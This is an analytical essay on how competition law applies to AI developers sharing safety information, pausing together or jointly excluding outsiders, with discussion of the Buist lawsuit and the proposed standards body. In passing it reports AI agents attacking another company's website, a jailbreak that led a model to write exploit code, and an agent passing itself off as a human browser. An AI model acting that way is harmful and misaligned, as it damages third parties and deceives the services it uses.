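Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions and leave enough competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is generally safe if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and access is on fair terms. A standard that members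 enforce by exclusion is not voluntary, so it needs closer examination. In a case much like *Radiant Burners*, Belgian water suppliers agreed to let customers connect only washing machines and dishwashers with a label of conformity. They said they were protecting drinking water, but only manufacturers and official importers could get the labels, so the scheme obstructed independent importers. The European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's finding against them in *IAZ v. Commission* (1983).

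### Sharing safety information

AI developers, their lawyers and competition officials have been arguing since 2025 about how these rules apply to safety. They often fail to distinguish between sharing safety information, agreeing to slow down and jointly refusing to serve an outsider.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways competing developers could work together. They could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, exchange research methods or share computing power for safety work. Some of this already happens. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, but only models already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead,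 2026) suggests that they may have set this limit because they feared regulators. Felstead offers no direct evidence, and ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the limit just as well.

The legal risk is fairly low if the firms share only technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law, and Congress exempted such exchanges the next year. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the 2014 statement is a useful model for reports of AI vulnerabilities and misuse, but it probably does not cover discussions of release dates or investment in training.

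Suppose a developer tells its competitors that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to write working malware. They can use the warning to fix their own models, and it reveals nothing about the developer's prices or plans. If the developer adds that it will therefore delay its next model until March, a competitor also learns that it can delay its own model without falling behind. So the people who exchange safety reports should not also plan releases.

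### Agreeing to slow down

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, raised the possibility of developers slowing down or pausing together if each could verify that the others had stopped. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat such a pact as an agreement to limit output and rule it illegal per se.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to the scheme.

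- If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work.
- If they promise one another to pause, the risk is greatest.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. The Fashion Originators' Guild had the same problem. He thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. That seems optimistic, because the engineers also claimed to be protecting people who had never hired them, since anyone may cross a badly built bridge,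 and the Supreme Court rejected that argument.

The developers might do better to rely on the NCAA case than on the prospect of catastrophe. They could argue that a pause was a necessary part of a joint testing programme, much as common rules are a necessary part of a football league. The argument would be strongest for a short pause limited to the model that had failed its tests. But a court could well reject the comparison, because AI developers, unlike football teams, can make their product without one another.

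On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The second of its three steps was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on development. According to a legal review by Holland & Knight, these limits could cover the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged the legal obstacles. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

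Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whether OpenAI could safely cooperate without an exemption would depend on what the companies were doing together, because joint tests and a joint timetable carry very different legal risks.

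### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

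The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer, and that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it in public the same day. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation. *Allied Tube* confirms that competitors may lobby the government together.

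*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows how a public proposal can become an agreement. In the 1930s the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors in a letter that named them all, asking them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices. The distributors did much of what he asked. The Supreme Court held that they had joined a conspiracy, even without proof that they had discussed it with one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others and took part.

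The plaintiffs in *Buist* can compare Amodei's essay to that letter, but they have a harder case to make. The cinema manager asked for definite terms, and the distributors then imposed them. Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", which expresses an opinion but promises nothing. The plaintiffs also have to connect any slowdown with an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff cannot proceed merely by showing that competitors behaved alike. OpenAI had its own reason to be cautious, since it had already paused some of its training after its AI agents attacked the website of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more than the replies to the essay do, if it leads to evidence of what the companies discussed.

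SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Three days later, Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) described the main question as still undecided. Meanwhile, a group of nonprofits had sued all four companies and Meta in a state court for the opposite reason, asking the court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

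### Exemption or guidance

Current and former competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission before him, argued that existing laws covered dangerous and defective products and made no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needed no exemption because it was already legal. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, invited developers to bring him their specific concerns, and the department was considering new guidance.

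These statements conflict less with Amodei's request than they seem to. Kanter was talking about collaboration on safety and security, which is legal in many forms, whereas Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing threat information lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation.

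In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, though at least one was open to it, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber did not ask about refusing to serve an outsider, so the answers are of little help on that question.

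In 2000 the agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his opposition to an exemption does not imply that he opposes guidance. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. Developers can seek guidance on a specific plan by describing it to the Justice Department and asking for a *business review*, a letter that states whether the department currently expects to challenge the plan.

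None of this would necessarily have prevented *Buist*. Agencies use guidance and business reviews to tell firms what they intend to do, but subscribers, excluded competitors and state attorneys general can still sue. A judge may find an agency's views persuasive but does not have to follow them. Only Congress could give developers a complete exemption. Felstead suggests a narrower law that would let them limit output in response to a specific danger, for a fixed time and subject to review. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not currently protect such agreements.

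Informal encouragement from the government offers even less protection. In the 1930s large oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued in court that federal officials had known about the plan and approved it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that such approval gave them no immunity. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on policing themselves. According to Legal 500, the government invited them to regulate themselves together but gave them no legal immunity for doing so.

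A binding law would avoid most of these problems, because firms that obey the same law are not conspiring with each other. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, called for Congress to require risk assessments, audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. This is the argument about raising rivals' costs, which applies to public rules as much as to private ones. A legislature can answer it by exempting small firms or charging them less.

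### Jointly refusing to serve an outsider

Developers who agree to refuse service to a firm are more likely to be sued than developers who agree to slow down, because the excluded firm can point to lost contracts and has a strong reason to sue. The harm from a slowdown is spread over millions of customers, who would struggle to prove how much better their chatbots might have been.

Suppose several developers agree not to sell a service to any company that fails a common safety test. A judge would probably first ask whether the company needed the service to compete. If it did, *Northwest* suggests that the per se rule could apply, unless the developers had a convincing reason connected with the service itself. They might show that a careless customer could expose all of them to theft of their models. An argument that the company's own products were dangerous to the public would be much weaker,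 because it is close to what the Fashion Originators' Guild and the engineers argued, that somebody had to stop harmful conduct and the industry would do it.

The judge would also look at who wrote the test and who marked it. In *Radiant Burners*, competitors' alleged influence on the tests made the refusal look worse, and *Allied Tube* gives developers good reason to leave both jobs to people with no stake in the result. After *Northwest*, the members would not automatically lose for failing to give the outsider a hearing. They should still give it one, because a record of the evidence and the outsider's answer would help show that they did not simply want to get rid of a competitor.

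Pressure on third parties would be the riskiest form of exclusion. If developers threatened to leave a cloud company unless it dropped the outsider, they would be repeating what the dressmakers did to retailers. In the dentists' case, the Supreme Court said that it mainly reserves the per se rule for this kind of boycott.

### The design that carries least risk

The table ranks five ways to enforce a safety standard without a new law. The ranking is a judgment based on the American cases, because no court has ruled on any of these arrangements among AI developers.

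| Design | What the developers promise one another | Likely risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body publishes test results, and each developer decides alone whom to serve | Nothing about whom to serve | Low |
| Developers run a joint service that is useful but not essential, and admit any firm that passes the test | Common rules of admission | Moderate, probably under the rule of reason |
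| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to refuse service | Nothing directly, but the contracts depend on one another | High |
| Developers agree to withhold a bottleneck service | To refuse together | Very high |
| Developers agree to make suppliers or customers drop the outsider | To punish third parties | Highest |

Developers take the least legal risk if each decides separately whether to exclude a firm, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Browser makers come close to this, writing rules for certificate issuers together but deciding separately which issuers to trust. Developers could follow their example by letting an independent body write the standard under open procedures and publish the results. Each developer would then announce its own policy on firms that fail to meet the standard, record its reasons for every refusal and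 avoid discussing particular firms with the others.

Developers have to actually make their decisions separately. If every developer adopted the same policy in the same week after a private meeting, a judge could infer an agreement, as in *Interstate Circuit*. Each refusal is easier to defend if it makes sense even when the other developers keep serving the firm. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next large model by at least six weeks is an example of a choice a company can defend as its own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen the model's safeguards.

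The drawback is that developers who have made no promises to one another cannot punish a member for serving the outsider. In the terms used earlier, *F* is zero, so a developer will keep refusing only if it has nothing to gain from the sale. Browser makers met that condition because they lose no sales when they exclude an issuer, but developers that sell access to their models would have to turn away paying customers.

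A joint service with open admission may therefore be a better choice for some purposes, despite the greater legal risk. The members could share a testing laboratory or a database of accident reports and exclude firms that broke the rules. To avoid the per se rule, they would have to ensure that an excluded firm could still compete, which would also limit how much exclusion hurt it. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review of the plan in advance, though an excluded firm could still sue them.

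## What AI developers could withhold from an outsider

A company that fails a safety test has little reason to change unless other firms can deny it something it needs. A firm that builds products on other companies' models may need constant access to those models, but a *frontier developer*, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available, already has a strong model of its own.

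No group of AI developers is known to have refused service to a firm for failing a shared safety standard. Individual companies and the US government have cut off AI services for other reasons, and those cases give some idea of how much exclusion would harm an outsider.

### Paid access to the strongest models

A developer usually keeps its best model on computers it controls and sells the model's answers over the internet. The customer's software identifies itself with an *API key*, a kind of password that the developer uses for billing and can cancel at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold the most capable models, and Meta joined them in October 2026 with Muse Wonder, according to Patience (2026, *Patience on AI*). A customer that one of them turns away can go to the others.

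In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a tool for programmers that offers models from several companies. Supply would end on 12 November, and Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime. Two weeks before the notice, on 14 August, SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had also taken over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

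Cursor stood to lose little in the short run. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of its user traffic (Business Today, *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, 2026). Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for its Claude models on Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) points out that programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI directly.

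Cursor also had its own models. It built them on open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, partly to rely less on frontier developers, according to a company profile by Amplifying. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Cursor and SpaceX were training another model together.

The 5 percent figure may understate the loss, because some customers probably paid for Cursor to switch among all the leading models. OpenAI was also withholding its future models, including GPT-6 Astra, which might have won a larger share of the traffic. And Truell had a reason to play down the damage. Still, a company with so many alternatives would hardly have accepted an expensive safety standard just to keep OpenAI as a supplier.

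OpenAI didn't carry out the threat. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that added Astra. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

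The threat may therefore have won OpenAI better terms from a customer it distrusted, which is roughly how exclusion should work. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to settle. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. Without the text of the agreement, nobody outside the two companies can tell which conceded more.

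### A frontier developer loses a rival's model

In January 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for programmers at xAI, a competing frontier developer, who had been using the model through Cursor. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes an email in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team, "We will get a hit on productivity", but added that the decision pushed xAI to develop its own coding products.

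Despite the refusal, xAI's engineers went on using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which relies on a report in The Information. They reportedly used Claude's answers to train xAI's own coding model, a method called *distillation*. If so, even a few months of access gave xAI training data that Anthropic could not take back.

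Exclusion would be a stronger threat if it came with little notice, because a small company can lose customers in a week even if a good substitute would be ready in a month. Cursor had 76 days to prepare for the end of its contract with OpenAI. In June 2025, Anthropic had given another coding tool, Windsurf, less than five days' notice while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). But sudden exclusion would also hurt users who had done nothing wrong.

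### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it closed this gap by barring any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it does not serve. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates.

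Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also warns that these companies could use Claude to improve competing models. According to The Decoder, the sales restrictions could affect large firms such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

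This refusal differs from enforcement of a safety standard because Anthropic objects to a company's Chinese ownership, so the company cannot regain access by testing its models more carefully. It can only change its owners, do without Claude or get round the rule.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this restriction by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers. The figures come from Anthropic, which was trying to stop the practice, but they suggest that checking a customer's stated owner does little to stop customers who lie about it.

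OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, although some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide a user's location. RTÉ reports that this lack of access encouraged the growth of Chinese models. But Chinese companies had other good reasons to build their own, including a huge home market, so exclusion explains only part of their progress.

Distillation may also spread a withheld model's abilities beyond the firm that copied them. Moonshot publishes its models, and Cursor built its own models on them. If Anthropic's accusation is correct, Moonshot may have passed on some of the abilities it copied from Claude to anyone who downloaded its models.

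### The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US Commerce Department imposed a much broader cut-off in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5, then its most powerful model, and Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards for public use. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, known as a *jailbreak*. According to Anthropic, as reported by TechCentral, the researchers had simply asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found weaknesses and in one case wrote code that could exploit them.

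On 12 June the department placed both models under export controls. Its order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. It disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable competing models could do the same thing.

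The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after a national security review described in Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the order.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no figure. Spending data offer a rough idea of how easily customers can leave. OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, analyzed about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Anthropic's share of these companies' spending on the two developers fell from three quarters at the beginning of 2026 to about half in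 September.

The shutdown, Anthropic's outages in the spring and OpenAI's release of cheaper models in the summer may each have contributed to that fall. Whatever the cause, the shift shows how little ties a customer to one developer. One start-up founder told the newspaper that his company was moving towards OpenAI partly because it did not want to rely on a single supplier.

A government can cut a developer off from all its customers at once, including those who reach its models through cloud companies. A consortium cannot do this unless every supplier joins. About a month after the shutdown, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. Losing the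 American market would be a far larger penalty than losing anything a few competing developers could withhold, but imposing it would require the government's authority.

### What open-weight models can replace

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, are published, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The weights are a very large file of numbers that a computer can use to answer questions without contacting the developer. A user who already has the file can therefore keep running the model after the developer closes his account. TechCentral observes that no authority can recall or pause a model once its weights are public.

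In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. It has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's powerful desktop computers, according to Patience. If compression reduces each parameter to half a byte, the file takes up about 408 gigabytes. A company could store its own copy and use it even if every developer refused to serve it.

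Running a model for a few employees is much easier than running it for millions of customers, which takes a data centre. An excluded firm might also miss later versions and technical support. The consortium could withhold these, but it could not take away the copy the firm already had.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate a year earlier was about twelve months, and the lag may well have changed since. Benchmark scores can understate the gap, because a developer may train its model to do well on the tests. More recent evidence is less exact. In mid-2026, TechCentral described DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, as "closing in on frontier-class capabilities."

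With a three-month lag, an excluded firm would be using in December what its competitors had used in September. That delay could be serious for a security company trying to find flaws before attackers do, but it might not matter at all to a business that sorts customer emails. Hindustan Times reports that many companies have found they do not need the most advanced model for most tasks, and use cheap Chinese open-weight models for some of them.

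Suppose a company spends $300 million a year on programmers. The strongest model saves it 20 percent, or $60 million, and the best open-weight model saves it 16 percent, or $48 million. If developers refuse to serve the company, it can switch to the open-weight model, so its exclusion loss is the $12 million difference. If the chance of punishment is 50 percent, then by the compliance inequality the company would accept a safety standard only if it cost $6 million a year or less.

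Patience argues that open-weight models limit what developers can charge, even if few customers choose them. For the same reason, these models limit how much an outsider would lose by being excluded. This limit lasts only if companies keep publishing strong models, which is not certain. Meta released Muse Wonder as a closed model three days before it published Muse Spark Open.

Exclusion is also less effective against an outsider that publishes models it has developed itself. A consortium could make it harder for the outsider to earn money or train a successor. But this would not remove copies of a dangerous model that other people had already downloaded, so the sanction would have to work before the model was published.

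### Cloud computing and chips

A developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model and many more to serve its customers, and it cannot replace them with a downloaded file. Nvidia designs most of the chips sold for this work, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips in their data centres. A developer without chips of its own would struggle to stay at the frontier if all of these companies turned it away.

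Computing power is therefore the strongest candidate for a bottleneck service, but AI developers as a group do not control it. The main exception is Google, which designs chips, rents them to other companies and trains its own models. Some cloud companies also own stakes in developers. Microsoft holds about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon owns a large share of Anthropic, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes. These links could help a consortium recruit suppliers, but pressuring suppliers is the riskiest form of exclusion under competition law.

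Some possible members of a consortium also buy computing power from possible outsiders. Anthropic began renting capacity from SpaceX in May 2026, four months after it cut off xAI's programmers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls the deal ironic because xAI makes a direct competitor to Claude. Clubic reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. If that is right, SpaceX could probably harm Anthropic more by withdrawing this capacity than Anthropic could harm SpaceX by withholding Claude.

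The dependence may already affect whom Anthropic is willing to refuse. According to State of AI, Anthropic could have dropped Cursor in August, as OpenAI did, because its terms bar customers from building competing products. It offered Cursor more capacity instead. State of AI suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its revenue from Cursor and its access to SpaceX's chips, though Anthropic gave no reason.

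An outsider that chip suppliers refuse to sell to can still rent chips from a smaller cloud company or use an intermediary in another country. Smugglers have taken restricted Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. The outsider can also keep using the chips it already owns, but these gradually become outdated, and it would need new ones to train a much larger model.

A developer with its own chips and models loses least from exclusion. Google's programmers can use its Gemini models on its own chips, so a refusal by OpenAI and Anthropic would barely slow them. SpaceX owns a large data centre, a frontier model and, since August, a popular coding tool. Musk said he "couldn't care less" about losing OpenAI's models. He would have said so either way, but SpaceX was well placed to manage without them. Both companies still rely on outside manufacturers for their chips.

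So the developers that can most easily ignore a consortium are among the largest, and they can train the most powerful models. Exclusion would do more harm to a start-up that rented all its computing power, even if its models were less dangerous.

### Early access to models that find security flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could carry out a cyberattack by itself. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of more than 40 companies it called Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security firm CrowdStrike. Members could use the model only to find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

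Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, warned that the project might be an illegal group boycott. Google could fix its browser before smaller competitors could examine theirs, and those competitors would be more exposed to attack if Anthropic later released the model to everyone. CrowdStrike had a similar advantage over the small security firms that Anthropic had left out. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

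Singh's account of the commercial harm is persuasive, but her legal argument lacks evidence that the partners agreed with one another to keep anyone out. Anthropic owned the model, and a company may generally decide alone whom to supply. Her argument is stronger for the information the partners shared, because an agreement to withhold jointly developed security advice from competitors would involve all of them. She recommended that the group ask the Justice Department for a business review.

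AI Central, which draws on her article, adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Anthropic and other Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, later took a step towards setting one by proposing a common framework for scoring how serious a jailbreak is. The group had begun with a service its members valued and then moved on to rules, the order Aviram recommends for a private association. So far it has proposed only the scoring framework, with no penalty for a developer whose model does badly.

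An outsider's disadvantage is greatest in the first months. It can look for flaws with the strongest model it can buy, and the developer's competitors may soon offer one nearly as good as the one being withheld. In August, about four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its own "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Outsiders also get some of the benefit without anyone breaking the rules. When Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including any of Microsoft's competitors outside the group.

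A frontier developer needs other companies' security models less than most firms do, because it can use its own. Denying it such a model could also undermine safety, because thieves might steal the weights of a developer with weak defences and could then use them against anyone. The New York Clearing House similarly endangered its own members when it left the trust companies without support in 1907. A consortium would do better to share urgent security warnings with everyone and withhold something less important to public safety.

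### App stores and model-hosting sites

Outside China, Apple and Google decide which apps appear in the main phone app stores. An AI company removed from these stores could still offer its chatbot through a website, and Android users could install its app from elsewhere. The chatbot would be less convenient to use and the company would lose some new customers, but businesses that use its models through an API would not be affected.

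Parler, a social network popular with the American right, shows what can happen when several companies withdraw their services at once. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed its app within three days, and Amazon stopped hosting its website soon afterwards. Losing the app stores mainly made Parler harder to reach, but losing Amazon's servers shut the whole service down for about a month, until it found another host. Apple readmitted the app that spring after Parler agreed to moderate the iPhone version more strictly. This suggests that an app store can change a company's conduct if it offers a clear way to be readmitted, though Parler was much weaker than a frontier developer.

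Open-weight developers mostly distribute their models through hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A site can delete a model, but anyone who has downloaded it can upload it elsewhere or share it directly. In early 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. Removing a model from the best-known site might reduce the number of casual users, but it would not stop a determined one.

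### Connections between AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or changing a company's records. Agents need ways to connect with other software and with one another. Anthropic introduced one common method, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and Google introduced another, Agent2Agent, in 2025. Both companies published their methods and later handed them to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, so neither company can stop an outsider from using them.

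The owner of each website or business service can still turn away a particular agent, though the agent may get around the refusal by disguising itself. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, complaining that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. If a website cannot distinguish an agent from a person, it cannot exclude the agent without also inconveniencing its customers.

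Connections could become more valuable if agents come to do much of their business with one another. A developer whose agents could not pay, book or negotiate would then have a poor product, as a railway would have had if no neighbour accepted its cars. For now, an agent can usually use the same web pages as people, and a frontier developer can sell its model without an agent.

### Insurance

Insurers, not AI developers, decide who gets insurance. Unlike nuclear operators, American AI developers need no federal licence that makes them show they can pay for an accident. A developer without insurance could stay in business and pay claims from its own funds or its investors' money.

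Withholding insurance would also put an outsider at little disadvantage if few developers can buy enough cover for a large accident. Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI, and in 2025 several large American ones asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

A law or large customers could change this by requiring developers to have insurance. Developers could also set up a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did, and admit only firms that met a safety standard. Members would then have a financial reason to inspect one another. But a very large accident could cost more than all the members together could pay. An outsider would also lose little from exclusion unless its customers insisted on insurance.

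### How the services compare

The judgments below apply to a frontier developer that has a strong model of its own. A company that only builds products on other firms' models would usually lose more.

| Service | Who controls it | What an outsider would use instead | How it leaks | Does a frontier developer need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access to the strongest models | A few competing developers | Another developer's model, an open-weight model or its own | False accounts, intermediaries, distillation | Useful for its programmers, but seldom essential |
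| Cloud computing and chips | Chip designers and manufacturers, large cloud companies | Its own chips, smaller cloud companies | Intermediaries, smuggling | Yes, unless it already has enough chips |
| Early access to models that find security flaws | The developer of each model | Its own model, or a competitor's a few months later | Shared findings, public software updates | For a short time at most |
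| App stores | Apple and Google | A website, direct installation | Other companies' apps that use its model | Helpful for reaching consumers |
| Model-hosting sites | The owners of the sites | Another site, direct file sharing | Copies uploaded by users | Only if it publishes its weights, and then very little |
| Connections between agents | The owners of websites and business services | Ordinary web pages, open protocols | Agents that pass as human users | Not yet |
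| Insurance | Insurers | Its own funds or its investors' | Policies from other insurers | Not unless laws or customers require it |

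## Whether a group of AI developers would hold together

By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety standards body. They had chosen FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, as its model and were discussing who might run it. They had not announced what it would do to a developer that ignored its standards.

### The bodies and plans so far

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members exchange research and safety information, but a developer could manage without it.

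In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a testing body whose approval developers would eventually need in order to sell in the United States. He expected the industry to provide most of its funding, because the testers would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted each frontier developer to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with much the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). His other two steps were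 common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and talks between the United States and China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers. It has since begun working with some evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before that essay. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the Authority would support outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how developers should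 keep the safety promises they have already made.

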